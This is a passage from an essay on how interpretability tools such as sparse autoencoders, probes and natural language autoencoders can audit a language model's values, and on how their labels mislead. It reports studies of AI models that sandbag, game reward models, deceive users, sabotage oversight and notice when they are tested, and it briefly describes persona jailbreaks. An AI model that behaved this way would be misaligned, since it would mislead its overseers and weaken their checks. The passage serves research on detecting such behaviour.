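Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual measures of quality would reveal a poor dictionary in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or close to its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing a feature changes the intended fact and leaves others alone. The other parts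 were still trained, so these versions were not wholly random. But if a largely random dictionary scores this well, a high score can't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

In 2025, the AxBench benchmark found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple methods at steering a model toward a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial defense in *Steering LLMs?*. They argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders, partly because of how it selected and labeled features. They labeled features with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post by topic. A feature active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" became a candidate for that label. They kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

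With features chosen this way, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but less well than asking the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that steering tests a label causally. If steering with a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label can't be just an accident of the dataset that suggested it.

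This is good evidence that some features do what their labels describe, but weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary, because the method discards most features. The method also needs texts already tagged with the concept, which an auditor looking for an unknown value does not have. Because partly random dictionaries did just as well on causal editing, a successful intervention does not show that the model itself uses that feature as a unit.

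### Results that change with the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, and changing only the seed can produce a different dictionary. To measure how different, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. A feature that reappeared in 71 of them would have a rate of 71/95, or about 0.75.

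The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Each one also contributed less to the reconstruction. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, still degraded the reconstruction less than removing the stable ones.

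As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Two people could each use a pair of arrows to describe every position on the same tabletop, even if none of their arrows pointed in the same direction. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders may divide the same information into different features.

This matters if a developer wants to act on a single feature. Suppose a "hostile intent" feature appears in one dictionary and not in the next. The model may contain nothing like hostile intent, or it may contain related information that the second dictionary divides up differently. In the second case, subtracting the feature would remove only part of that information, and which part would depend on the seed.

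Training a second sparse autoencoder is therefore a useful check on a suspicious feature, but it can't expose an error that every run shares. For example, an autoencoder design that favors common features will miss a rare one whatever the random seed. The check could also lead an auditor to dismiss something real. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so discarding features that don't reappear will disproportionately remove rare ones.

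### Probes that detect what the text already shows

A probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder, and its builder can score it on examples with known answers. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive texts readings of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest texts readings of 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive text has the higher reading in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

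A high AUROC does not show what the probe is responding to. If the deceptive examples contain an instruction to lie, or written reasoning about how to lie, the probe can succeed by recognizing those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this with probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that gave the behavior away, such as those in the instructions or the model's reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

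They also trained models to show a behavior without ever mentioning it. The probe for bias scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. The probe for sandbagging scored 0.51, compared with 0.89, so it could barely tell the two groups apart.

The result matters for values found only in a model's internals, because a probe's published score may come from cases where anyone reading the transcript could have found the same thing. Probes don't always fail this way, though, since they did point to Cedar in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran.

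Relying on text can also cause false positives. A probe that has learned the vocabulary of deception may flag an honest model for discussing deception, much as the probe for intent to harm responded to a malicious character in a story.

The straightforward check is to remove the telltale text and score the probe again. Another is to give the transcript to a classifier or a person with no access to the internals, since a probe that does no better than they do adds nothing. These checks catch dependence on open statements but can miss subtler habits of style. A filter that removes only references to sandbagging would leave in place the double negatives that set off the probes in that game. Even if a probe passes, many of its positives could be false if the disposition is rare, because the AUROC does not take rarity into account.

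### False claims in fluent explanations

Natural language autoencoders are another source of error because their explanations can contain false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation wrongly said that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The researchers had another model extract the checkable claims from many explanations and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject.

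More training improved reconstruction, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests why. The study took a published natural language autoencoder for the model Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. If the reconstruction depended on that claim, it should have become noticeably worse.

The explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. The score held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and collapsed when the main content words were missing, which indicates that it depended mostly on the general meaning. Training is therefore unlikely to remove a false detail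 that barely affects the reconstruction.

An explanation can fit its activation well overall and still be unreliable on the point an auditor cares about. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one published model to test separately whether reconstruction can detect an unrelated explanation and whether it can detect a single false claim. The reconstructor turned written explanations back into activations, and the explanation whose activation was closer to the original counted as the better match. The correct explanation was a better match than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it was a better match than alternatives that differed from it by one false claim only 60.2% of the time.

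There were only 35 of these harder comparisons, so the standard error was 6.7 percentage points. The result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, and the real figure could be 50%. The test was also easier than a human reader's task, because it used the original activation as a reference, which someone reading the explanation never sees. A single claim can matter a great deal to an auditor. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the model suspects that the user is deceiving it" share a theme, but only the first would be a reason to consider correction.

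Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to a claim that recurs across several neighboring tokens, because in their tests true claims recurred more often than false ones. They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse by more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Checking for recurrence helps filter out stray inventions but is less useful against a persistent misreading, which may recur for as long as the subject of the conversation stays the same.

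A newer remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalized those it contradicted. Accuracy rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Extended training also made explanations worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

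The same study has more encouraging evidence. The researchers asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or when a book was written. It was nearly always more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. So the explanations can contain real information that a model does not report when asked directly.

All the tests of accuracy so far concern claims that someone can check against the text, but no text can establish whether a model believes it is being tested or intends to mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness indirectly, by changing conditions that should affect whether a model believes it is being tested. The explanations mentioned a test more often in safety and ability tests than in ordinary use. Across eleven tests, making the prompts more realistic reduced these mentions or left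 them unchanged. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but deny that these checks show it is a belief. A representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Making a prompt more realistic changes its wording as well as any belief the model has about it, so the objection holds for this evidence. The two flagged coding transcripts show how easily a conversation's subject can be mistaken for a belief about the conversation.

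### What causal tests and agreement can settle

The strongest general check on a reading is to change the relevant activation and see whether the model's behavior changes as the label predicts. This kind of intervention can rule out a label that describes a mere correlation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to test an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, changed the related words too, and steered the model by the same method as in the experiment with odd and even numbers. This produced the intended change about half the time.

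A reading can be right even if an intervention based on it fails, because networks often have several routes to the same output. If a researcher disables one, another may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and warns that it can lead researchers to incompatible explanations of one behavior, each with apparent causal support. Successful interventions can also mislead, by pushing the network onto a route it does not normally use. Some causal methods have produced explanations even for random networks, so they too need the comparison with randomized weights.

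A successful intervention also does not show what kind of state the researcher changed. Šekrst and Geld agree that the altered state in the odd-and-even experiment helped cause the model's choice, but they argue that it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the same steering.

Agreement between different tools can narrow the possible interpretations. In one test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a coding tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Those references might have looked like evidence of a dishonest aim. The researchers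 then used an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had relied on that figure more than on the tool's result. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.

Agreement between methods is most informative when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. A probe and a sparse autoencoder that read the same layer may both detect the concept of deception in an honest model. Their agreement would rule out an error specific to one tool, but not the mistake of inferring that the model is deceptive. Evidence from outside the network, such as training data, is more independent. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This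 led the researchers to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

An explanation of behavior should also help people predict what the model will do in a new situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this standard to tools that read a model's internals, using odd behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

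An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to make it more accurate than an agent that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually included both what the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's explanations explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behavior. This result is a reason not to treat the tools' output as an explanation before anyone has run the experiment. The tools may still be useful for choosing experiments, which the study did not test because the agents could not intervene on the model. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted aims, but narrow training may have made those aims unusually easy to read.

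## Who names a feature, and what the name decides

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without descriptions. OpenAI researchers named feature 10 "toxic persona" after reading the passages that activated it. Developers who act on such a finding will mostly see the name, so its wording can determine whether a correction looks necessary.

### How a feature gets its label

Dictionaries contain far too many features for people to read, so researchers usually have language models write the labels and grade them too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, followed this procedure for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model:

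1. They collected 20 passages that activated each feature, recording how strongly it responded to each token.
2. Three language models each supplied a short description of what the activating passages had in common.
3. A model read each description alongside a mixture of activating passages and random ones, and guessed which had activated the feature.

A label scores 0.9 when a model uses it to sort 18 of 20 passages correctly, and about 0.5 when the model guesses. The score can be high even if the feature has no coherent meaning. When Kim and colleagues classified features by fixed score cutoffs, 58% of those that a slower review judged incoherent were classified as well explained.

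A feature's name can depend on which passages someone chooses to show the labeler. Kim and colleagues took five from each of four levels of activation strength, but many labelers see only the strongest examples. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron (one of a network's own units, not an item in a learned dictionary) that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "The *Titanic*" and "travel in the age of steam" are both reasonable labels for it, depending on how many of the weaker examples the labeler reads.

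Someone also has to choose which features to examine, since nobody reads all of them, and that choice depends on what the researchers are worried about.

### How OpenAI found and named the "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues began with nine versions of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after training on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. They ran these versions and the original model on the same 44 test prompts and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.

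They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that made its answers most malicious. For each of these, they looked for the greatest strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. They studied the ten features with the largest effect under that limit. To name them, the team read the passages that activated each one most and consulted descriptions by another model, o3.

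The web passages that activated feature number 10 most strongly include wartime airmen laughing about firing into mansions, a mock-patriotic history that praises Texas for bringing back slavery, and a news report on awards for the year's most sexist public remarks. In chat logs, the feature responded most to passages that users had flagged as offensive and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). One jailbreak told the model to play a career counselor who ignores ethics and the law.

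That example suggested the feature had to do with playing a character, so the team tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A model picked out the jailbreaks that asked for a transgressive persona. The feature's peak activity separated these from the ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from the other jailbreaks with 0.93.

The team also found that the words in GPT-4o's vocabulary closest to the feature's direction include "killing", "executions" and "assault", but also "allot" and "freeing". When the team steered GPT-4o with the feature, the model answered in the style of what they call a "comically evil character". When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

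The steered answers are weaker support for the name "toxic persona" than they appear, because the team selected all ten features for making GPT-4o give malicious answers. Two of the others are labeled "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", after the content of their passages. If the team had named the features by their effects, all ten could have been labeled "malice". The passages and the jailbreak test are better evidence for the name, because they did not depend on how the team selected the feature.

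Steering shows that the feature's direction can affect behavior, though only some kinds. Steering with this feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, even though most of the training sets consisted of false advice. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods.

Besides the rise at 5% bad training data, the feature was active in another case where the main test showed nothing. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming problems scored 0% for misalignment, yet the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model. In other tests, this version deceived users, sabotaged oversight and invented facts more often. The feature had detected a real problem that the main test missed, which supports using it as a warning. But it was barely active in models that gave some malicious answers after training on human-written data,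 so it does not reliably warn of every problem. The team thinks those answers had a different cause, because they appeared only as the models became incoherent.

The search also depended on OpenAI's definition of misalignment, which did not count a wish for more power alone. When the team searched the cheating model using tests for deception, sabotage and invented facts, two other features stood out, and the team named them "deception" and "description of crimes". A company with different concerns would have written different tests and might have named different features.

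Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by repeating the first step on the training data alone, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature still ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features also made the top 100. However, an auditor who started from that list would have to read each feature and decide which ones to worry about.

### Rival names for the same feature

Several other names would fit much of what Wang and colleagues found. The choice between them depends on how the feature responds to texts that fit some of the names but not others. The same edit looks like a different kind of act under each name.

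| Name | Result that would favor it | What subtracting the feature seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Active when the model plays a cruel character, even a polite one, and quiet for harmless characters | Remove a bad character |
| Offensive speech | Just as active on a list of insults with no speaker | Filter unpleasant content |
| Villain dialogue in fiction | Active on a villain's lines in a novel, but not on the same words in a news report | Take away a writing skill |
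| Permission to break rules | Active when a user lifts a harmless rule, with no cruelty involved | Close a security hole |

The published evidence counts against the name "villain dialogue in fiction", since the report on the sexism awards is journalism. The jailbreak test supports a name that involves a character, because the feature responded less to jailbreaks without one. But the test compared transgressive characters only with other jailbreaks and ordinary instructions, not with harmless characters such as a pirate or a grandmother, so we can't tell from it whether the feature responds to toxic personas specifically or to any vividly described role. Testing a few hundred prompts that ask for harmless roles would help settle this.

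Every row of the table describes the same edit, which subtracts one direction from the model's activations. Hardly anyone would object if the direction were named "toxic persona", but if it were named "villain dialogue in fiction", people would ask whether novelists could still use the model. That question is reasonable under either name. Wang and colleagues limited steering by capping incoherent answers, but a model could stay coherent while losing the ability to write a convincing villain or to recognize abuse. A developer considering such an edit should test for the losses that the less alarming names suggest.

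### How well labels identify features

A feature can have several possible labels, and it can also share a label with other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two small language models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

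McCann measures how far a label narrows down the choice of feature:

I = log₂ N − Σ (n / N) log₂ n

N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. The result is in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose four of eight features share the label "plural nouns" and the other four each have a unique label. Identifying one of the eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The shared label leaves an average uncertainty of (4/8) × log₂ 4 = 1 bit and the unique labels leave none, so the labels supply 2 of the 3 bits. In the real collection, the labels supplied 6.65 of 9.5 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven features.

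This may overstate the problem for a whole dictionary. Many of the labels concern grammar, where a few terms describe many patterns, and some of the features that share a label come from different layers and may carry much the same information. But the labels overlap mainly because they are short. Of the labels, 73% had three words or fewer, and most published labels are just as short. The experts knew what they were leaving out, and recorded in separate notes that one "plural nouns" feature responded in algebra and another in scientific writing.

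The usual score can't detect this overlap, because the label "plural nouns" may predict the activity of all 101 features quite well. The overlap hardly matters for a grammatical label, but "deception" could just as easily cover one feature that responds when a character lies, another that responds when someone exposes a lie, and a third that responds to advice on avoiding fraud. If an auditor reports only that "the deception feature" was active, readers can't tell which of the three it was, and perhaps only one would be a reason to examine the model further.

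A label that correctly describes when a feature is active can also be wrong about what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model pointed out that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included this disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction should have produced more disclaimers, but at a strength of about a third of the activation's typical size, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared.

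Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of this effect was damage to the model. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B against a similar feature, the model dropped its disclaimer and began speaking as a collective "we" without losing coherence. They also screened the 50 features most closely tied to the Qwen model's introspective style, including the disclaimer feature, and found no other coherent change of voice, because the output broke down before its tone changed.

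In a further experiment, the researchers suppressed three features of the Qwen model, whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three turned recipes into sentence frames with placeholders instead of content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers to various prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. A developer who wanted a less philosophical model could not have told from the labels that the edit could damage its recipes.

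Features with similar labels can have different effects. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features whose short descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers steered against it. For a question about the color of a sapphire, three features all seemed to concern the color blue, but the passages that most activated one of them were not about blue in particular.

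### Neurons with one main job

Much of this trouble comes from having to invent features. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a model's own neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, an OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. Studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to understand than this result implied.

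Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to detect an arbitrary mixture of things started with one thing and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

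In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John". The two triggers look unrelated without that information, and an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

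If these findings hold up, auditors can label parts the model already has, which do not change with an autoencoder's random seed. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

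Better units make labels more accurate, but people still have to choose the words. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing. Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is also a fairly easy test. The label "crime" would pass whether the neuron responds to crime reports or to plans for committing crimes.

A value might also involve many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as before. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even with accurate labels for neurons concerning secrecy, persuasion and money, an auditor would still have to decide whether to call their joint activity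 "fraud" or "salesmanship".

### When a label contains a judgment

Labeling a feature "toxic" both describes and condemns it, whereas labeling it "plural nouns" only describes it. A labeler can condemn a feature without any evidence, because labels are usually scored on how well they predict when the feature activates, and the condemnation doesn't affect that score.

Suppose a feature is active on passages that criticize AI companies. A labeler could call it "criticism of AI companies", "hostility toward developers" or "disloyalty". All three names would help a model pick out much the same passages, so they could all receive the same high score. But "hostility" attributes an attitude to the model, and "disloyalty" also implies that the model owes the company something. If the company's audit then reports that the model has a disloyalty feature, it presents the company's dislike of criticism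 as a finding about the model. An employee looking for threats to the company might choose "disloyalty" in good faith, as the most natural summary.

In a milder example from the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues group the toxic persona feature with several sarcasm features under the heading "misaligned persona". In chat logs, those sarcasm features respond most strongly when a user has asked for sarcasm, and a sarcastic reply is then appropriate. The heading has some basis, since steering with these features made GPT-4o malicious. But a developer who saw only the heading might mistake ordinary sarcasm for a sign of misalignment.

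Banning evaluative words from labels altogether would be a mistake. If a feature responds only to sexist remarks about women, "sexist remarks" describes it better than "remarks about women." Correction also requires a value judgment, because a developer has to decide that a tendency is bad enough to change. That judgment belongs in the decision to correct, where other people can see and dispute the reasons for it. If the label already contains the judgment, the decision seems to follow from the measurement alone.

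### Checks on a name

One precaution is to have people label features without knowing why they were selected. The labelers in the OpenAI study knew that all ten features had made the model malicious, which may have affected how they read ambiguous passages. They could instead have been given the ten mixed in with a few hundred unrelated features. Some passages are offensive on any reading, so the labelers would still sometimes guess why a feature was selected, but they would base that guess on the text.

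Labelers should also read the passages before they see anyone else's suggestion. Kim and colleagues watched three experts use suggested descriptions. One read the suggestions first and later reversed three decisions, which the researchers attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one meets. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The expert looked for passages on that theme, found few, and rejected the description, but accepted it on a second look after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who usually began with the passages made no such reversals. This is weak evidence because it rests on one expert, but reading the passages first takes almost no extra effort.

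Asking for at least two competing labels would help even more, because researchers could then test which one fits better. McCann proposes a suitable test but does not try it out. A researcher takes two similar features and finds passages that each activate only one of them. A model then uses the first feature's label to pick out the passages that activate that feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the model will be right about half the time. The same method could compare "toxic persona" with "offensive speech", using passages for which the two labels lead to different predictions. It could not decide between "criticism" and "disloyalty", which lead to the same predictions, so there the labeler should choose the more neutral word.

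Labelers from outside the company are the best protection against a preference that its whole staff shares. The three experts in the DECODE study differed mainly in how strict they were. Combining their work raised accuracy to 0.62, from between 0.37 and 0.41 for each expert alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the gain came from replacing more of the automatic labels with hand-made ones. Voting on the features that more than one expert had labeled corrected a net total of only nine. The study tested technical accuracy, and its experts had similar training and no stake in the answer. When a name expresses a value judgment, outsiders help only if their interests or values differ from the developer's. Three language models trained on similar text may agree on a name because they share a bias.

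Researchers should run causal tests before giving a feature an evaluative name, but a dramatic result is not enough to justify the name. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it answer, "I am a smallpox virus." That reply is no reason to think the model secretly identifies with smallpox, and researchers should be similarly cautious about a comic villain who appears only under strong steering. A more useful test would vary the steering strength, include random directions for comparison, and check whether the feature contributes to harmful answers at the levels it reaches without steering.

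If a model has never given a harmful answer, nobody can run that last check. The feature should then keep a descriptive name, such as "quoted speech by cruel or offensive people". An auditor could still report that the feature's activity had risen sharply after a round of training, which would be reason enough to examine the training data and test the model further.

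## Whether a silent representation amounts to a value

Even if an auditor correctly identifies what a model's internal activity represents, the model may not value it. Harmless models also represent cruelty, if only to refuse cruel requests, so the claim that a model values cruelty requires further evidence about how the model uses that representation.

### From a concept to an aim

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are stances toward something that can be true or false. Chalmers argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the stance and the proposition. For example, a model that believes banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group may simply be well informed, but a model that has this as a goal is dangerous. A model might also merely suppose it to work through a hypothetical case.

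Most interpretability tools don't get this far. A sparse autoencoder lists active concepts, and researchers have only begun to detect how a model joins concepts into propositions. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that uses separate probes for names, countries and the links between them. It can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. This shows what the model takes to be true, but Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals. Researchers can check the result about Greg against the text they gave the model, but they have no such record of the model's goals.

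Theories of what an internal state represents mostly appeal to information, to use, or to both. On the information view, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. On the use view, it represents cats if it leads to behavior directed at cats. Desire depends mainly on use. On the classic principle, as Chalmers gives it, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

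The principle suggests that we can tell an aim from a habit by changing the belief and seeing whether the action changes too. Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, and it put chocolate in recipes. Suppose it thinks a recipe has a 90% chance of a high score with chocolate and a 50% chance without. If it wants high scores, it adds chocolate. Now suppose someone convinces it that developers have fixed the error that rewards chocolate, and its estimate for chocolate drops to 20%. A model that wants high scores would leave the chocolate out, while a model with a mere habit would keep adding it. The original experiment came close to this test, because the model's new beliefs guided its actions when it exploited errors it had only read about.

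A model doesn't need a mind to have a goal in a broad sense. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, and a developer worried about harm can use the word the same way.

### Standards borrowed from belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

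- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are logically consistent and don't change when someone rewords the question.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the state, as one would on a belief, to work out what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Other researchers had built probes for truth that scored over 80% on sentences stating common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

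To illustrate use, they imagine a model that represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, and so recommends an umbrella when it rains. If researchers push that representation toward falsity and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was relying on the belief.

Coherence, uniformity and use, as criteria for belief, also apply fairly well to values. A model that values privacy should protect it however the user words the request, in medical conversations as well as in code, and the value should affect what the model does. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart, because a value isn't true or false. This is a serious problem because it leaves no known answers to score a probe against.

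It is also harder to show that a model uses a value than that it uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model with the goal of telling the truth and a model with the goal of deceiving people would both do better with more true beliefs. An auditor can therefore show that a model relies on a belief without learning which of these goals the belief serves.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for representation in general. A model's internal activity must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Philosophers dispute the third condition. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither explains anything on its own. Herrmann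 and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for belief, since any representation of truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

The requirement that a system use a representation matters more here, because without it even smoke would represent fire, simply by carrying information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation requires only carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. They would then represent every value they have read about, including those they never act on.

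### Wanting something and valuing it

People often want things that they don't value. A smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette and see nothing good in having one. On one influential account, people value what they judge worth pursuing when they think calmly and honestly, and this may conflict with what they desire. The smoker's craving still satisfies the principle linking desire to action, since he will walk to whichever shop he believes is open, so the principle can't distinguish a value from an urge.

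In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss a still higher standard, the capacity for a "conception of the good". The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who has in mind a capacity that a person exercises over a complete life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that today's AI systems have this capacity and don't expect future ones to have it unless developers build it in deliberately.

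An urge and a considered value are both values in the broad sense of a lasting tendency. They matter equally for preventing harm, since a model could act on either. The difference matters more to someone who objects to correction, because it is harder to defend removing something the model would endorse on reflection than removing an urge it would disown.

### Dispositions that never show

Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to the simple conditional definition of a disposition, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. A glass packed in foam would survive the fall, but it is still fragile, and the foam only masks its fragility. Other dispositions, called "finkish", vanish when something triggers them. For example, a live wire is disposed to give a shock, but if a sensor cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire, nobody who touches it will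 get one. The definition can also attribute a disposition to an object that lacks it. A steel cup fitted with a small explosive would shatter when dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the explosive only mimics fragility.

A model's values could stay hidden in similar ways. In Kaplan's experiment, a few sentences of written reasoning may have masked what harmful training had done to Qwen. In a finkish case, a developer might install a monitor that subtracts a hostile direction whenever its reading crosses a threshold. The model would have a hostile disposition until something provoked it, and the monitor would then remove the disposition before it could affect the answer. Whether the value is real depends partly on whether one counts the monitor as part of the system, since the model would act on the value without it.

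Steering can act like the explosive in the cup, as it may have done when the toxic persona direction made ordinary GPT-4o malicious.

These possibilities explain how a value could be real and yet never appear in a model's behavior. They also make it easy for an auditor to excuse a failed prediction by claiming that something masked the value. That claim deserves weight only if the auditor can say what the mask is, give separate evidence that it exists, and predict what the model will do without it.

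### Information that a model does not use

As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and some property. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h)

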